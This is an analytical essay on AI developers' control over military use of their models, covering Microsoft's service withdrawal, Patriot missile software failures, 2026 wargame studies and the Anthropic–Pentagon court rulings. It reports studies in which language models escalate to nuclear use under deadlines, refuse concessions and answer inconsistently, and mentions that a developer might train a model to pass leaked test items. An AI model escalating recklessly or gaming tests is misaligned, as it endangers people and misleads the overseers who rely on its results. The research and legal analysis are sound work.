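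Microsoft applied a published rule, gathered evidence and told Israel's defense ministry what it was doing. It withdrew specific services rather than closing the ministry's whole account, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. These steps are much easier to defend than an order to cut off service to troops during an offensive.

But the review was too slow to secure the data. The unit, called Unit 8200, appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its service, but the surveillance could continue if another company agreed to host it.

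Smith also acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. A developer whose model runs on a classified network would find it even harder to learn how the model was being used. An invoice might show that use had tripled in a month, but not whether analysts were translating documents or tracking civilians, and far fewer people could safely tell a journalist.

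### What a developer could use in a crisis

Hardly any contractual right would be useful during a 90-second missile attack. A right to block forbidden requests could take effect immediately, but only if the developer had already built a filter into a system it ran. A right to suspend service might work during a campaign lasting days, if the developer could see the misuse and its managers agreed on what they had seen. Suing, ending the contract or withholding the next model would usually take weeks or months to have any effect.

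Officers could have broken either of Anthropic's two bans during an attack, and Claude would have kept running unless it refused. Even with a contractual right to suspend service, Anthropic could only have asked Palantir or the Pentagon to do so on a network like that.

Other powers do not depend on a contract. A company that runs a service can cut it off even if doing so breaches its contract, and a court would probably not hear the case until after the battle. An employee with enough access might be able to cut off the service without the company's permission. Every developer also makes thousands of training choices that affect how its model answers, and very few of them appear in any contract.

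A no-veto clause gives an armed force little protection if the supplier still runs the system. If the Pentagon had mainly feared in February that a company would stop an operation, it should have worried more about OpenAI, which keeps control of its own filters, than about Anthropic.

For missile defence and other time-critical uses, the armed force should run the model on its own computers, keep a version it has already tested and have a different system ready in case the model refuses a request. Developer-run clouds are better suited to slower work, such as searching surveillance records, where cutting off access is less likely to lead to deaths and might prevent a serious abuse. A contract could still require the developer to give notice before ending service, so that a planner doesn't find out halfway through an operation.

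## What a developer knows that a commander may need

A developer that can't stop its model may still know how the model fails. Its engineers know what they trained the model on, which tests it did badly on before release, and what other customers have complained about. This knowledge is the best practical reason for an armed force to consult the company.

### Advice and permission

Suppose an engineer warns a planner that a model mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers in one in 20 snowy satellite images. This is advice, and the military's testers can check whether it is true and the planner can ignore it. If the engineer says instead that the company doesn't allow its model to choose targets, the company is withholding permission, and the planner learns nothing about the images.

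A commander can have good reasons to reject an engineer's sound advice against relying on a model. If an enemy is about to launch and no analyst is free, a model that is wrong one time in 20 may be much better than nothing. The engineer knows the error rate but not what else the commander has available, so the engineer should report the error rate and leave the decision to the commander.

A developer that dislikes a war could easily describe its objection as a reliability problem, and one that wants its contract renewed could play down a real fault. The military can guard against both by asking for the error rate and the test that produced it, so its own staff can repeat the test. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons withholds permission, but the Pentagon could use the same method to check the reliability judgement behind it.

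### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the Army's air defence missiles, was protecting the nearby air base, but it never fired. The cause was a software fault, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains in detail. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

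When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time to predict where it would be next. The radar then searched only inside a window, called the range gate, around that point. If the object turned up there, the system treated it as a Scud and tracked it. If the window was in the wrong place, the system missed the object.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. Each converted tick was therefore about a ten-millionth of a second short. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error had reached a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this moved the window.

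| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the window had shifted by 50 per cent and a Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The designers had little reason to worry about this because they built the system to fight aircraft in Europe, where it would run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept it in one place and left it on.

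Israeli crews found the problem first. They had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grew steadily, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. But GAO found that officials had not used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. The officials assumed that other crews didn't leave their systems on for eight hours or more.

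The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long. When the Scud arrived on 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day because wartime transport took time to arrange.

The crew could have managed without the new software by restarting the system, which reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Advice to restart every eight hours would have dealt with the fault if it had reached crews at any time in the previous two weeks. It would have been nearly useless once a Scud was on its way, because the battery might still have been restarting when the missile landed.

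Dhahran is good evidence that technical knowledge can save lives, but weaker evidence for giving a company a consultation role. The officials who sent the vague warning worked for the Army, and nobody at the manufacturer was withholding the answer. Even a restart might not have saved the barracks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) points to a long controversy over how well Patriots performed against Scuds in that war.

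### What Patriot crews did not know to doubt in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, on their screen. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both airmen.

An RAF inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the aircraft around them.

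Two of the other causes concerned what the system's users knew about it. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering weapons from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

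Commanders then tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, an officer at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

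The officer either didn't know or forgot how two settings worked together. A developer can explain this kind of thing to users well before a battle. An engineer at the main contractor had once told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could fire at almost anything that met its criteria, since few friendly aircraft would be up there. Patriot worked in much busier skies. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles.

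The armed forces had warnings of their own. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automatic mode and raised them with the people developing the system and its training, without success. After the shoot-downs, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Knowledge inside an organisation doesn't necessarily reach the crews who need it, and a developer's warnings could easily fail to reach them too.

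Patriot crews needed to know when to trust the computer and when to double-check it. Telling them to distrust the system wouldn't have been good advice. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriots had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and Hawley thinks a heavy missile attack requires nearly full automation because people can't keep up.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says missile attacks are often too fast for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. The Air Force had used a permission requirement to make up for the crews' lack of technical understanding, which protected friendly aircraft but sacrificed the missile defence.

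### How language models behave in simulated crises

Engineers could calculate Patriot's clock error after any number of hours, but researchers learn how a language model fails mainly by giving it many problems and counting the results. In 2026, several teams did this with simulated international crises.

Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 behaved in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every one. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, although the models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

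*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) adds evidence from simpler games. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each of four sets of rules. Under the basic rules, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Letting the models communicate cut that to 42.5 per cent, while telling them that the game would last exactly ten rounds raised it to 100 per cent.

A tester who tried GPT-5.2 only without a deadline might have reported that it was too cautious. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of each scenario. His 21 games are also a small sample, and the models may be less warlike in other settings. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were close to people's at first but diverged in later rounds, and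 their explanations emphasised stability and cooperation.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models give the same advice twice. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered every prompt five times each, producing about 380,000 answers.

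On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but not in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

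An officer who asked a model once would see one confident recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it. But a consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in under 2 per cent of answers.

Some failures would be very hard to guess. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The experiment's prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win and that a nuclear launch wins at once, so the rates are weak evidence about a real crisis. A force working with allies would still want to know about the effect of language.

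### Right once and right every time

Inconsistency also affects much easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

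In a test by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of models' wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The test used only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But a planner who uses a model to search satellite images is relying on visual perception, the skill at which the models are weakest.

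Small error rates also add up over a long list. If a model identifies each vehicle correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 30 per cent chance of getting all 40 vehicles on a list right. If the errors have a common cause, such as snow, it may get whole batches wrong. A developer that publishes only its model's average score hasn't told the planner whether to expect scattered errors or clustered ones.

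### What the tests leave out

None of these researchers tested a fielded military system. They used commercial or openly available models with general instructions, while a military version may have different training, access to classified documents and additional software. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing any such setup separately. Their questions were multiple choice, the models could not request more intelligence or consult an ally, and there were no human answers for comparison.

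The tasks were different as well. A model that threatens nuclear war while playing a president may be good or terrible at separating warheads from decoys. The developers have also released newer versions of many of these models, and the newer versions may behave differently.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) argue that the source of AI models' escalation is still unknown. They ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, considers wargames useful for exposing a model's failures but says they can't establish that the model is safe to rely on. On that view, a commander can use this year's results as a list of things to test, such as deadlines, repeated questions and changes of language, but not to estimate how often a system will fail in the field.

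### The armed forces can run their own tests

The Pentagon could reply that it doesn't need a developer for any of this. Payne, at King's College London, and Jensen's team, from a think tank and Scale AI, found these patterns without working for the companies that built the models. The Pentagon has more money than they do, as well as classified data and crews who can test the models with the prompts they actually use.

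Armed forces may also know the setting far better than a developer does. A developer couldn't have known that a battery in Kuwait was waiting for its communications equipment, or which missiles Iraq owned. At Dhahran, the designers were wrong about how people would use the system, and users found the fault. Hawley writes that developers often fail to anticipate operational problems, so users must work out how best to use an automated system.

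This is a strong argument against leaving the assessment to the developer, but the developer's knowledge can still be useful. Jensen and colleagues couldn't explain why the models differed, because the companies don't disclose their training data and methods. An engineer with access to both is more likely to find out why a model confuses two vehicles and whether it will confuse others. A developer also hears from all its customers. The Army learned about the clock from Israel, and an air force might learn from a mapping company's complaint that a model misreads pictures taken at dusk.

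Even this advantage has limits. Engineers can't trace every answer a model gives to its cause, and they may never have tried the task in question. They will often have to tell a commander that nobody at the company knows. That is still useful, because the commander then knows not to assume that someone else has tested the task.

### Remedies that need no permission

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish the model's known limits in a form that crews can use. The Dhahran warning about "very long run times" was accurate but too vague to be useful, and "Performance may degrade in bad weather" is little better. Each entry should name the task and the model version, give the error rate and the conditions, and suggest what to do instead. The military version would have to be secret, since an enemy who knew that a model mistook fuel trucks for launchers could use fuel trucks as decoys.

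Developers also have a reason to warn about everything, because a long list protects them from blame. A crew that receives 200 warnings will probably remember none of them. The armed force should choose the few that matter for each job and teach them in training, as it would with the limits of any other equipment.

Joint testing would help find limits that neither side knows about. The developer's engineers can suggest where the model is likely to be weak, while operators supply realistic tasks and interruptions. They should ask each question many times, in different words, with and without a deadline. They should also include unscripted situations, because Hawley found that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later Patriot tests, especially when operators met situations they had not seen before. The armed force should keep some test problems secret from the developer, which might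 otherwise train the model to pass them.

A technical duty desk would let a planner ask a security-cleared engineer how the model performs at a particular task. The engineer would have no power to approve or forbid anything, and the planner could go ahead if nobody answered. Such a desk would suit a strike planned over hours but not an attack lasting 90 seconds.

The desk would probably be more useful for sending out warnings than for taking calls. The Patriot Project Office sent out warnings in 1991 and still failed, so a desk would need stricter procedures. It should state a specific limit even if the figure is uncertain, give an interim remedy while engineers work on a permanent one, and make sure every unit has read the message. The armed force could run the desk itself and call on the developer only when its own staff could not solve a problem, which would also keep most operational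 details away from the company.

Review after use depends on records. The Defense Science Board complained that there was often too little data to establish exactly why Patriots had hit friendly aircraft. For a language model, the armed force should save each important prompt, the answer, the model version and what later turned out to be true. Without these records, a planner may be unable to reproduce a bad answer, since the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

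The developer needs only part of that record. To correct a model that confuses fuel trucks with launchers, its engineers need examples of the mistake, but they don't need to know which country the trucks were in or whether anyone bombed them. The armed force might prefer not to share even those examples. It would then have to leave the fault uncorrected or fix it without the people who trained the model, and other users of the same model might never learn of the fault.

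## What US courts have said about a supplier that keeps limits

The Pentagon does not have to buy from an AI developer whose terms it dislikes, however useful the developer's knowledge is, and Anthropic never claimed otherwise. The 2026 lawsuits were about whether the government could go further and exclude the company from all defence work. Two courts gave different answers within a month of each other.

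### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. Lin describes the meeting in her August order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, using Heck's account, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.

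Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his order would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

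Hegseth based the formal decision of 3 March on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, comes from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Section 4713 of Title 41, which covers public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because companies challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

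### Lin's ruling: open bargaining is not sabotage

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" one of them. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they gave it an "operational veto". On 27 August Lin held that the terms did not meet it, because Congress was dealing with covert acts and hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, had spent months telling the Pentagon exactly what it would not agree to.

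The government's lawyers said that a company as hostile as Anthropic might secretly sabotage a later model. Judge Lin found nothing to support the inference that a company that bargained stubbornly would commit sabotage. She added that many of the department's software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, so this ability did not set Anthropic apart.

Hegseth also skipped safeguards in the statute. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. One milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract.

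Lin's most important finding for other companies was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's best answer was that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without treating them as a security risk. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the press, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

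The government has more freedom to react to speech as an employer or customer than as a regulator of the public. Judge Lin held that telling thousands of contractors to shun a company went well beyond a customer's powers, and that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard for customers. Under her ruling, the Pentagon may drop a supplier over a contract term but may not punish it for criticising the Pentagon. The two may often be hard to tell apart, because a company that refuses a term will usually have to explain its refusal to its staff and the press.

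Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Under the Fifth Amendment, officials must normally warn an American company and let it respond before they label it a security risk and bar it from government work. Anthropic learned the facts behind its designation only after it sued. An earlier conversation might have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Officials can act first when a threat is urgent, but Lin saw no urgency, and the department controlled when it would install any new model.

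By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no authority for his ban on all commercial dealings. The government's lawyers also said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers but won almost everything else. It did not win a right to the Pentagon's business. Lin (2026) had already written in her March order temporarily blocking the penalties that the department could switch to other AI suppliers if it followed the usual rules.

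Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The objection is fair for suppliers that run their own models, but it is weaker against this ruling because Anthropic could not enforce its limits on the Pentagon's systems.

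### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: motive does not matter

The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

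The D.C. Circuit issued its final decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must be read with the words before it, which describe what spies and saboteurs do.

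CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how the majority read the Act. (CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.) Judge Katsas read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". A person can do either without meaning harm. In his view, the Act is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

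Suppose an officer wants Claude to choose and attack missile launchers without anyone approving the targets, but Anthropic's terms forbid it. On the majority's reading, Anthropic is controlling how its product operates and declining to allow one of its functions. That can make the company a supply chain risk even if it announced the ban openly, the department signed the contract, and the ban would prevent a terrible mistake.

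The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others don't require malice. A crew whose software won't work is also in the same danger whether the supplier is a foreign spy or a conscientious American. But almost every software licence restricts use in some way. A licence for 500 users denies the program to a 501st, and hardly anyone would call the seller a threat to national security.

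Anthropic also told the court it could not control Claude once the department had deployed it, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. This did not persuade the majority that the danger was gone, because, as Huamani reported, it thought the fear of changes made before delivery was reasonable.

At the hearing in May, the judges had also raised a broader worry. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so it needed another reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. Lin thought that reason was mostly the company's public criticism, while the majority in Washington was willing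 to accept the department's judgement.

CCIA quotes the majority as saying that courts owe the department "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security". Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Lin also accepted that judges should defer to the government on security, but she wanted some evidence of a threat before doing so.

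### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same definition. She found, from the neighbouring words and the Act's history in Congress, that the definition was aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody about its limits. On her reading, the department could still refuse to buy Claude but could not use a law against subversion to exclude the company.

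She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. That fits badly with a law about risk. Officials normally investigate whether a supplier might betray them, but under this definition the contract's terms could be enough to identify a threat.

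The government can reasonably reply that an exclusion also removes Claude from other companies' products. The Pentagon mostly obtained Claude through such companies, and a department that refuses Anthropic's terms directly may still receive them inside a larger product from Palantir. Lin considered this argument under the older statute and was unconvinced, because Michael's memorandum did not mention it and ordinary contracting rules seemed able to deal with such cases. The department could also require its main contractors to disclose any limits in the software they use.

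Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about hidden threats, and it would do the Pentagon little harm, because a buyer can refuse to sign a contract if it objects to limits the supplier has disclosed. The majority's reading gives a defence secretary wide discretion over other suppliers. OpenAI, which runs its own filters, is safe only as long as the secretary considers its restrictions reasonable.

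### Why both rulings can stand

The courts were interpreting different laws, and neither court has authority over the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Who decided the case | Lin, in California | The D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

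A judge could agree with both readings of the statutes, because it is harder to call someone an adversary for refusing a contract term than to say that "any person" who refuses one is controlling the product. Lin also dealt with much broader orders than the exclusion at issue in Washington, including Trump's instruction to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and both findings covered the March designation. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in an exclusion that Hegseth made on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin was reviewing broader orders, which explains part of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

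For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more to the Pentagon's suppliers, because one valid exclusion keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, including work for civilian agencies and sales to defence contractors for unrelated projects. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

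Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 Act lets an agency postpone that notice when national security urgently requires it, so this argument depends on whether the urgency was real.

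Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. If the court agrees to rehear this case, it will ordinarily set aside the three-judge panel's judgment while it decides.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling in the California case, though it is unclear whether it has. The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides asked that court to wait for the decision in the Washington case. That case was still open in mid-November, and no settlement appears to be public as of early December.

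### What the rulings mean for a right to be consulted

Anthropic lost in Washington over limits fixed in advance, which are the mildest way to constrain an officer. A developer that demanded consultation during operations would probably have an even weaker case under the 2018 Act. In his memorandum, Michael treated the alleged "approval role" as a further risk on top of the contract terms. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage policies, so her ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat a company that had.

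Neither court considered whether consultation would be wise. A judge reviewing an exclusion decides whether the secretary acted lawfully, and a lawful decision can still be foolish. Henderson's dissent shows only that Congress had not given Hegseth this way of punishing Anthropic for its limits, not that the limits were sensible.

The rulings also leave the government free to agree to consultation. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and let OpenAI keep control of its filters. A contract could require a planner to ask a developer's engineer about known faults before a six-hour operation. That should raise little constitutional difficulty, because the commander would still make the decision. A developer's veto over military operations would be more doubtful, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

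Even a contractual right to be consulted might be hard to enforce. If a commander ignored it, the developer could usually seek only money from the government, and only afterwards. A developer that supplied its model through a contractor might have no contract with the government to sue under. A later defence secretary could also decide that the clause was unreasonable and exclude the supplier under the majority's reading of the 2018 Act. The right is therefore likely to last only as long as the Pentagon wants it, unless Congress writes it into law.

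### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel a developer

Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to keep working for the military. Lin thought this undercut the designation, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and too dangerous to use. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed it.

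The Act lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other orders. It covers services as well as goods, and it applies to anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work. The government's case would be strongest if it ordered more of what Anthropic already sold. If the military needed extra computing capacity for Claude during a war, for example, the president could probably make Anthropic serve it ahead of a commercial customer such as a bank.

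It is less clear that the Act could remove Anthropic's two bans. The federal rules for these orders let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could say that its usage policy is one of those terms, since every customer accepts some version of it. The government could reply that the rule covers matters such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for military customers. The purpose of the Act favours the government, because a supplier could otherwise defeat any order by adding a condition to its standard contract. But the power to decide whose order is filled first does not clearly extend to changing the rest of the agreement.

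An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain requests would go further. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that a model without those refusals is a different product. The government might cite Trump's 2020 use of the Act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators. That order shows how broadly a president can interpret the Act, but General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators, so it is weak evidence that the Act can compel a company that objects to the product.

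Anthropic would probably raise the First Amendment too. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and the company could argue that the government was forcing its engineers to express values they reject. The government would answer that it was buying a tool, and that nobody reading a target list on a classified network would take it for Anthropic's opinion. There is little precedent on how either argument applies to training a language model. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, a much smaller demand than making them change a model.

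None of this would help an officer with 90 seconds to stop a missile. The rules give a company at least six hours to accept or reject even an emergency order, and retraining and testing a model would take far longer. The officer could keep using an isolated copy of Claude without any order, and the government could settle any claim for breach of contract later.

The government might more plausibly compel a supplier in a war lasting months, when the supplier might refuse to renew its contract or deliver a new version. If the government forced the supplier to make a new version, it would have to trust a model made by people who had not wanted to make it, and some of the engineers who understood it best might resign. A department that already fears hidden limits would do better to order continued access to a version it has tested than to demand a new one.
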